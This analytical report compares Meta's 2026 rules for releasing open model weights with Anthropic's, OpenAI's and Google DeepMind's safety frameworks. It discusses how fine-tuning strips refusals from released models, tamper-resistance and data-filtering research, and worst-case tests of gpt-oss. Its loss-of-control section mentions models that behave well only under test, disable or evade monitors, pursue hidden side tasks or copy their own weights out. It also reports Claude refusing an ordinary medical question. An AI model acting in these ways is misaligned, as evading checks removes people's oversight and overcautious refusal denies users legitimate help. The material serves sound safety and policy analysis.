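The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the tenth power gives the chance that all ten fail. A pass@10 of 75 percent corresponds to success on about 12.9 percent of attempts. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for attackers, who can often try again easily. But a category score is an average over many challenges, so it can hide large differences between them. A model that always solves three quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest also scores 75 percent.

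Suppose that Meta wants to offer a model in its apps and through an ordinary API, and also to publish the weights. It has 50 challenges in each of three categories, and gets these invented results:

| Category | Hosted model with tools | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking websites | 70% | 74% |
| Breaking weak encryption | 58% | 64% |
| Analysing compiled programs | 72% | 78% |

The hosted model scores below 75 percent in every category, so the closed deployment is moderate risk or lower and needs no harder tests of this kind. After fine-tuning, the model scores 78 percent in one category. That makes the open release provisionally high risk, and Meta will not release the weights until staff finish the harder tests. Meta would also have to hold back an API that let customers fine-tune the model.

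The difference between 72 and 78 percent is only three challenges out of 50, and a different selection of challenges could easily have erased it. If every challenge were equally hard, the model's chance of success on each attempt would have risen from about 12.0 to 14.1 percent. It is reasonable for a threshold this sensitive to trigger more testing, but it would be a poor reason to ban a model.

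#### The harder tests

In the harder tests, the fine-tuned model might have to break into a network of several machines with standard defences, move between machines and reach a target. It might also have to find and exploit a serious flaw in a large, real program. Meta would consider the open release high risk if, for example, the model completed at least one difficult corporate-network challenge in ten attempts without setting off any alarms, or if staff obtained working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

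If the model does neither, and no other test result points to high risk, the release is rated moderate risk or lower, which for these two outcomes allows Meta to publish the weights. Meta assesses large-scale scams separately, by identifying the steps that currently hold criminals back and testing whether the model removes them.

These examples are much more demanding than the general standard. If a model carried out nine tenths of a break-in and a human hacker did the rest, the model would be a material factor in the attack, but it would not meet the example because it had not completed the challenge alone. A model that set off one alarm would not meet it either. Meta partly covers this gap by including a test of whether a model can automate any single step that now limits attackers. But it does not list success on that test among its examples of a high-risk result, so managers would have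 to decide what a success means.

If the open release is high risk, Meta must find mitigations that work. It lists filters on inputs and outputs, strict limits on use, monitoring for abuse, identity checks and logging. None of these restrains people who run the weights themselves. Meta also says it will study whether the ability helps attackers or defenders more, and consider giving early access to major software companies, widely used open source projects and security services. For the model in this example, that would probably mean giving defenders limited access and keeping the weights private.

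The rules have a gap if Meta plans only the closed deployment. Staff then don't have to fine-tune the model for the cyber tests, so they may not discover that it can reach 78 percent. Meta would then protect the weights as it would a moderate-risk model's, although a thief could train the model further as easily as a downloader could. Meta considers stolen weights when it decides whether a model is critical for chemical and biological weapons, and it would make sense to do the same for cyber risks.

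The table of risk levels may contradict the two ratings. It describes a moderate model as one that could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario "across plausible deployment and development scenarios". If an open release is plausible, the example model would have one rating for all deployments. The cyber rules probably prevail, because they are more specific and rate each deployment separately.

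### What a refusal score means for a downloaded model

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta relies heavily on refusals. It requires evidence that a model above the moderate level reliably refuses dangerous requests, including under typical attacks. Meta illustrates this with BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which includes information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time in ordinary use, and 40 percent of the time "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta may raise these figures for a more capable model or a riskier deployment.

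A model could therefore meet the illustrative criteria while giving unsafe answers to one in five requests in ordinary use and three in five under attack. The word "all" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the same 40 percent of requests must get safe answers under every attack in the portfolio. It could also mean that each attack, taken alone, may succeed on up to 60 percent of requests, in which case different attacks might succeed on different requests and together get unsafe answers to nearly all of them.

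Even on a hosted model, a 40 percent refusal rate gives little protection against a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of being refused, the chance of five refusals in a row would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a question once is more likely to refuse it again. Meta can also notice when someone keeps asking a hosted model how to grow a pathogen and close the account, whereas someone running the model at home can try as often as they like.

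He can also retrain the model, and then the original refusal score may be almost useless as a measure of his copy. A model that scored 95 percent on BioTIER at release might score close to zero a week later.

The criteria for an open release therefore depend on whether the "typical" attacks include retraining. Meta's section on biology does not list retraining among the attacks, but its general rules require it to consider an adversary who can retrain open weights. If the general rules apply, staff must fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and then check that it still refuses at least 40 percent of the time. Few current safeguards are likely to pass this test, so for a model with high biological risk before safeguards, "deploy with mitigations" would mean nearly the same as "do not release". If staff test only clever prompts, Meta could release that model based on refusals that a user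 can train away.

The stricter reading fits the text better, because Meta says that mitigations should withstand attacks that are realistic for the deployment, and retraining is a realistic attack on an open-weight model. But Meta doesn't give an explicit refusal score after retraining, which would have settled which reading is right.

Meta could also reduce what a model knows by filtering its training data, an approach its announcement mentions. A model that never learned how to produce a pathogen has less for an attacker to unlock. Staff would still have to train the model on the missing material to see how easily it could learn it. For scientists who need the dangerous knowledge, Meta proposes giving trusted researchers access to models with fewer refusals under controlled conditions, which does not require publishing the weights.

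### Loss of control

The new third domain covers situations in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. The two outcomes Meta lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. For example, a model might behave well only when it detects a test, or disable the software that monitors it.

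Staff begin with fairly simple checks of whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. A model that can do either goes on to harder tests, such as doing the research of a senior engineer or evading a monitor. Staff also measure how the model tends to behave. Meta's illustrative criteria include a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 percent on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents.

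Meta thinks loss of control is about as likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. It therefore adds no test for open weights in this domain, although its general rules on further training and on attackers who retrain the model still apply. The view is reasonable for a model that escapes from its developer's own machines, but less so for monitoring, because whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to monitor it at all. They can also retrain the tendencies that Meta measured, so a good honesty score at release is weaker evidence about the thousands of altered copies that may follow than about Meta's own copy.

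Meta also leaves for later research the danger that an AI system might copy its own weights to outside machines, acquire money or computing power, and keep running there. Keeping weights private gives some protection against this because the system would first have to steal them, which it wouldn't need to do after an open release.

### Who approves a release

The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and is responsible for the reports, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. The two officers assign the model's risk level together. In one passage, Meta allows either of them to approve a deployment, ask for more testing or require more mitigations, but in another it requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

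Naming the two officers makes clear who is responsible for a bad decision, but both work for the company that wants to launch the model. Employees may report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. All reports eventually go to an internal governance team and the same two officers, which is awkward if an employee thinks one of them broke the rules.

In version 2, the board of directors has only a general role, overseeing the company's product and regulatory compliance. In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised to let the independent board approve the release criteria and review releases against them, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reports. He wants other AI companies to give their boards the same role, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

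Approving the criteria could give the directors real influence if the criteria are specific. The board could settle the question that version 2 leaves open by requiring a minimum refusal score after retraining. If it approved the phrase "moderate or lower" instead, the two officers would still make the decision.

The power to review a release is less clear. Zuckerberg promised a review of whether each release "adheres" to the criteria. It is not clear that this would let the directors stop a release, and he did not commit to finishing the review before the weights go out. The directors would also depend on evidence from Meta's staff unless they hired their own testers. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect them, which limits their independence. Even so, a director who had to sign off on a release would have a reason to ask what happens when someone retrains the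 model, which is more than version 2 requires of the board.

### The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework

According to Mint (2026), when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, it said the model had passed release criteria derived from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta had given version 2 a different name in April, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still used that name on 9 July.

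A limited search did not find the text of a framework with the new name, so it may be a third version or only a new title. Two days before the release of Muse Spark Open, Help Net Security described a model card for Muse Wonder that covered the same three domains and used the same "high" and "moderate or lower" ratings as version 2, which suggests some continuity. But Meta could have kept the ratings and changed the tests behind them. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the 75 percent threshold for hacking or the refusal criteria for biology applied to Muse Spark Open, or whether the directors had approved the criteria that applied.

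Meta had promised that if it rewrote the rules, it would promptly publish the new version and justify the changes in the change log. The April log gives little reason to expect such a justification, because it lists the changes, including the removal of "stop" and "do not release", without explaining why Meta made them.

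## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Most safeguards can't survive the release of a model's weights. Monitoring, account bans and filters work only on machines the developer controls, and people can undo a model's refusal training by training it further. Dangerous knowledge that a model never learned is harder to add afterwards, but the most detailed public test of this used small models and covered only biology.

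The usefulness of an open developer's promise to "mitigate" depends on whether safeguards survive retraining. If none do, Meta can keep the promise in its 2026 rules only by withholding dangerous models or by publishing models that were never that dangerous.

### Which safeguards go with the weights

| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and logging | The developer's machines | The developer loses it, though a hosting company can monitor its own users |
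| Account bans and identity checks | The developer's machines | The same |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Separate programs | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Patches and withdrawal | The developer's machines | Old copies keep working |
| Refusal training | The weights | It stays until someone trains it away |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | It stays missing until someone teaches the model or hands it the information |

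*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the survey appeared.

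Developers can publish a filter along with the weights. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* complained in November 2024 that the "safety layer" Meta advertised for Llama was an optional download. Such a filter still helps a hospital or a small company avoid accidents, and it may deter an unskilled troublemaker. But Meta's thresholds concern people trying to cause a catastrophe, and those people will not install it.

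The remaining two safeguards are in the weights themselves. Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but leaves most of the information it has learned in place, so further training can make it answer again. Researchers had shown this by 2023, and Transformer cites a study that put the cost of removing Llama 2's safety training at $200.

Llama 2 is an old model, but refusals have not become much more durable since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open-weight models as "relatively easy to remove". Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, has a commercial interest in open release. Yet the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that safety training is the only mitigation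 that still applies after release, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it.

People can also remove refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them, so a hospital that trains a model on its medical notes could unknowingly make the model less safe.

Only one skilled team has to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can download the stripped copy it publishes. A developer judging how hard its safeguards are to remove therefore has to consider the most capable person who might share the result. The largest models are somewhat protected because retraining and running them takes expensive equipment.

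### Training a model to resist tampering

Several research groups have tried to make safeguards that are harder to train away. In TAR, a method from 2024, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining while training the model, and adjusts the model so that the attack achieves less. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge the model already has.

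Researchers usually measure a defence's durability in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly using a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these defences often report that their methods resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

The two figures are closer than they look, because one step can use many examples. With 16 examples in each batch, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples. Even so, several hundred steps is a weak barrier, because someone with the equipment, data and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run 1,000.

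Unlearning has done worse. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers broke leading methods by training models on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hidden subject. Defences that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which a developer with competitors will be reluctant to accept.

One problem is that designers train and test a defence against a narrow class of attacks, and it may fail against other kinds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the evidence, describes research on these defences as promising but robust protection as hard to achieve so far, according to Tse and colleagues. Casper and colleagues doubt that protection can ever be complete. They write that enough data and training can undo the safeguards on any model, so a developer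 can only hope to make the work laborious.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Meta has suggested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports the most detailed public test of this method.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, a program removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect biology terms, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the suspect documents from the final phase and put some back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power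 used in training.

The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and about as well on everything else the researchers tested, including school and college biology. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and some 300 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material, under more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier defences withstood. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, another defence.

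This is much better than anything researchers have achieved with refusals, but the attack was still small, using about one 1,800th as much text as the original training and taking around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and argue that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good data. The harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and making one about real weapons would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how large this obstacle is. It would probably matter more to the small, unskilled cells in one of Meta's threat scenarios than to the well-resourced experts in another.

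The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model got about half the questions right on a standard multiple-choice test, where always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, so they discarded questions that other models could guess without reading them. But the unfiltered model still had little dangerous knowledge, so the experiment cannot show what filtering would do to Muse Spark Open, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows when a large model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text.

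#### What filtering cannot stop

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's summary with the question. A person with an open-weight model can do the same by attaching a search tool or pasting in a textbook chapter. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the text.

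O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, an attacker could look it up without the model, so the model would add little. This is partly right, but human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows biology may likewise search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If the difference is big, filtering gives some protection even when the model has a search tool.

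OpenAI got a less encouraging result from filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two scored about the same on biology. A likely explanation is that half of a very large body of text is still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged, including many harmless documents.

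Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole area of science or engineering, and to fail for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. (Casper and O'Brien led the filtering experiment too, so the survey is not an independent verdict on it.)

Filtering training data can therefore help in one of Meta's three risk domains, chemical and biological weapons, though it makes the model less useful to scientists who work in the filtered fields. It is much less promising for cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming. The third domain, loss of control, depends partly on how a model tends to behave, and filtering has a poor record of changing such tendencies.

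A newer idea is to train a model so that a dangerous ability ends up in a separate module, which the developer withholds when it publishes the rest. Tse and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in July 2026, but only at small scale. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published the same month, says the company is also researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If this worked for large models, an open developer could offer the full model to vetted users and the version without the module to everyone.

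### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since no safeguard reliably lasts, a developer can test a model as if it had none. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

They first trained the model until it almost never refused, without making it less capable. They then made two specialised versions. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and gave it data from public sources, OpenAI's own collections and exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

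They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level if it would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. For biology, they added three Chinese open-weight models to the comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

- **Biology, OpenAI's tests:** The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though on most tests another one came close to gpt-oss as released.
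- **Biology, outside tests:** On four tests from SecureBio, it was on average about level with o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek with a browser.
- **Cybersecurity:** It scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training made little difference. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones.

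According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training, and OpenAI published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their tests. They did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had removed, which might have added knowledge that their method could not. They used fairly simple software around the model, had no real examples of unknown software flaws to train on, and did not combine gpt-oss with other models. They did not test self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below the High level. They also did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They relied on written questions and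 simulated exercises, so they did not measure whether a novice could do more in a laboratory with the model's help.

The margin in biology was also thin. The retrained model was roughly as capable as o3. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. An attacker with better data or methods than OpenAI had in 2025 might get further with the same weights. Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because small advances can add up.

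Despite these gaps, the study was unusually thorough. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harm. Meta's 2026 rules require a version of this test.

### When an open release is easiest to defend

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would not be dangerous enough to matter even if it stopped refusing harmful requests. This is the safest argument for publishing weights, because it still holds if the safeguards fail.

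Tse and colleagues include the same condition in their framework. They recommend full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the published model and the versions people may make from it, including uncensored and maliciously trained ones. They also want developers to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because people can make a published model more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

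For a more dangerous model, they suggest gradual release or access for vetted users. Z.AI took this route with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, then other users got API access, and Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations. The delay lets the developer change its mind. But if the last stage is still publishing the weights, the developer needs the same evidence about the model without safeguards as it would for an immediate release.

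This argument gets harder for Meta to make as models improve, because a model good enough to compete with the leaders is more likely to be above the threshold without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between versions with and without safeguards is wider for larger models. A high refusal score is therefore an even weaker guide to the risk of publishing weights for a large model than for a small one. Extra safety training, such as Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open, may discourage casual misuse, but it cannot replace a low rating before mitigation.

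### Closed safeguards fail too

Defenders of open release can reply that closed models don't meet this standard either. People find jailbreaks for every major closed model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which Tse and colleagues point out can override its refusals. Closed weights can also leak, as those of the first Llama did. Meta itself promises only to protect the weights of a critical model "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Defenders can argue that if safeguards fail either way, keeping weights closed gives up the benefits of openness for little added safety.

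Safeguard failures in closed and open-weight models differ in how long they last and how many people can exploit them. Transformer noted that attackers have to keep finding new jailbreaks for a closed model as the developer blocks the old ones. However, a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed keeps working.

Theft is more serious, because it is as permanent as publication, but it is uncertain and usually happens later. If, for illustration, thieves had a 10 percent chance each year of getting a closed model's weights, the chance that they had succeeded after three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can get them on the first day. A government that steals a model may also keep it secret, in which case the theft wouldn't help a small terrorist cell. But a thief who posts the files online does as much damage as an open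 release.

The reply is strongest against careless closed developers. A company that barely monitors its users, lets anyone fine-tune its model and guards the weights poorly may be only slightly safer than one that publishes them. The reply is also right that an open model shouldn't be compared with an ideal closed one. But it doesn't justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, since a closed developer can still strengthen weak protections.

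## How do closed-model developers justify their frameworks differently?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base most of their limits on what a model can do. They act when a dangerous ability appears, even if nobody has yet shown a complete route from it to a catastrophe. They add safeguards to the hosted model and secure the weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Meta objects that this approach restricts abilities that may never do any harm.

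Meta and the closed-model developers disagree less than Meta's wording suggests. All four companies begin by describing how people might use a model to cause a disaster, and OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, lists four situations that call for stronger protection:

- A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
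- A well-resourced team can use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, to create a new weapon that could do as much damage as Covid-19.
- An organisation relies heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage its work and so make a later catastrophe more likely.
- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because models are doing much of the research.

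Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections. They include filters on requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays people who report jailbreaks and takes measures against theft of the model weights. Most of these measures work only on machines that Anthropic controls.

Anthropic thinks every leading developer should have to show that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. For new weapons and automated research, Anthropic expects this to require weight security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. RAND designed that level to stop most operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies.

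In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 standard did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. It reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any request is more likely to cause this than theft is. By the same reasoning, an open-weight release is even more likely to lead to such widespread use.

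In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it replaced that firmer commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

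The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that passes the automated research threshold, if necessary, only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. GovAI worried that others would use the change to weaken their own commitments.

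Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives a broader reason for keeping control of a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back "when something looks wrong". A company that publishes the weights can hold the model back only before release. Amodei opposes halting AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, but he wants laws that slow it and require outside testing.

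### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Its Critical level is above the High level that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss. A model at the Critical level could open a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, rather than only widen existing routes. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

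A model that OpenAI rates High needs adequate safeguards before deployment and strong security for its weights during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has decided which safeguards would be adequate.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of this version, says that as models improve, safety will increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place". This is a reason to expect many models rated High and to release them with safeguards, which is harder to do when people can download the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI hardly specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Meta's phrase "sufficient mitigations" is open to the same objection.

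OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records the company's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this meant that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

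OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to its computing costs. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version when it assessed Astra in September. In May, it published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

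### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. Staff run early warning tests meant to alert them before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company must make a safety case (a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level) before general release. It may pause deployment or further development if the available safeguards are not enough.

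The company recommends a level of weight security for each threshold because someone with the weights can remove the safeguards. It recommends the strictest level where models could automate AI research. It has also acknowledged, as Meta stresses, that heavy security can slow innovation and make capabilities less widely available.

Google DeepMind also makes part of its commitment conditional. It argues that one developer's precautions do much less good if others don't take them too, so whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts similar ones.

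### The frameworks side by side

| | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Significant uplift toward a threat scenario, or uniquely enabling one | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Dangerous abilities, or heavy reliance on AI in sensitive settings | High or Critical ability in three fields | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts |
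| **Baseline** | Existing tools, including AI models in uplift studies | No general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes; existing AI models in uplift studies | For new weapons, a world with only the best AI of 2023 | For High biological risk, the tools of 2021 | Extra expected harm in reference scenarios |
| **Response at the top level** | Stop development | Develop and deploy only with mitigations | Stronger safeguards; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards during development; halt until OpenAI has set a standard for them | Safety case; possible hold on deployment or development |
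| **Weights** | May publish at moderate risk; restrict access above that | May publish if mitigations bring the risk to moderate or lower | Protect from theft; no route to publication set out | Protect from the High level upward | Recommended security level for each threshold |
| **If competitors release similar models** | No explicit rule, but their models can raise the baseline | The same | May rely on this, with published reasons and approval by two boards | May lower safeguards, on three conditions | May not follow its protocols if others do not adopt similar ones |

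OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against what the novice could have done in 2021, so its baseline stays the same when other companies publish powerful models. Anthropic's example baseline for new weapons, a world with only the AI of 2023, is also fixed. The baseline in Meta's uplift studies, by contrast, rises with each competitor's release.

Anthropic and OpenAI let competitors' releases influence their decisions, but at a later stage and more openly than Meta does. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's model only after confirming that the model exists and lacks comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one, but left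 out most of these conditions.

Anthropic calls a similar argument "marginal risk analysis". If it uses this analysis to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and how much the comparison influenced its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in that decision, Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to what other companies' models already make possible.

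If a developer first measures a model's total danger and then argues openly that an equivalent model is already public, outsiders can judge both steps. This is a better way to deal with competitors than Meta's. Meta includes test results for comparable models in its reports, which helps, but the comparison may already have lowered the uplift it reports, and no special approval is needed when that happens.

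### Do capability thresholds misdescribe risk?

Nuclear weapons most clearly illustrate Meta's point that an ability need not lead to harm. Meta wrote in 2026 that the main obstacle to building them is getting the materials, not the expert information a model could provide. A limit set at expert knowledge of nuclear physics would block models that could teach physics well, but would barely hinder terrorists. Some closed developers are no more cautious about nuclear risk. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treats nuclear risk as a subject for further research.

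A recent dispute about Anthropic's models supports Meta in a different way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether models in use on 15 July had reached an early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR, which had extensive access to unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. If so, a capability threshold was crossed with little immediate danger, as Meta would expect. Anthropic could answer that an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is serious.

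The same threshold has proved hard to measure. Anthropic counts it as met if AI makes two years' progress in one and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, from three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, it would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) to make two years' progress in that time.

Nobody can directly observe how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

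Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. The difference matters because Anthropic requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's view that capabilities are easier to measure than outcomes does not hold for this threshold.

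#### What precaution costs

Precautions also deny people some benefits. In one minor case, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer an ordinary medical question on biosecurity grounds. A closed developer can reduce these losses by exempting trusted researchers from its filters or loosening overly strict ones.

Meta has fewer options than a closed developer when it wants to publish weights. If a model passes an early threshold, a closed developer can usually add a filter and launch it anyway, while Meta would have to withhold the weights or release a weaker version. Meta therefore has a good reason to want fewer false alarms.

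But for the same reason, a missed danger is worse. Proving a complete route to harm is slow and expensive, and even the laboratory trial of 153 novices left the size of the uplift unclear. A developer that waits for proof may have to publish a model without knowing whether it is dangerous.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows why an earlier trigger can help. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to concluding that the model had reached the Critical level, and in that time it could keep testing and strengthen its controls. If it had published the weights on 7 August because the evidence was incomplete, the later finding would have come too late to withhold them.

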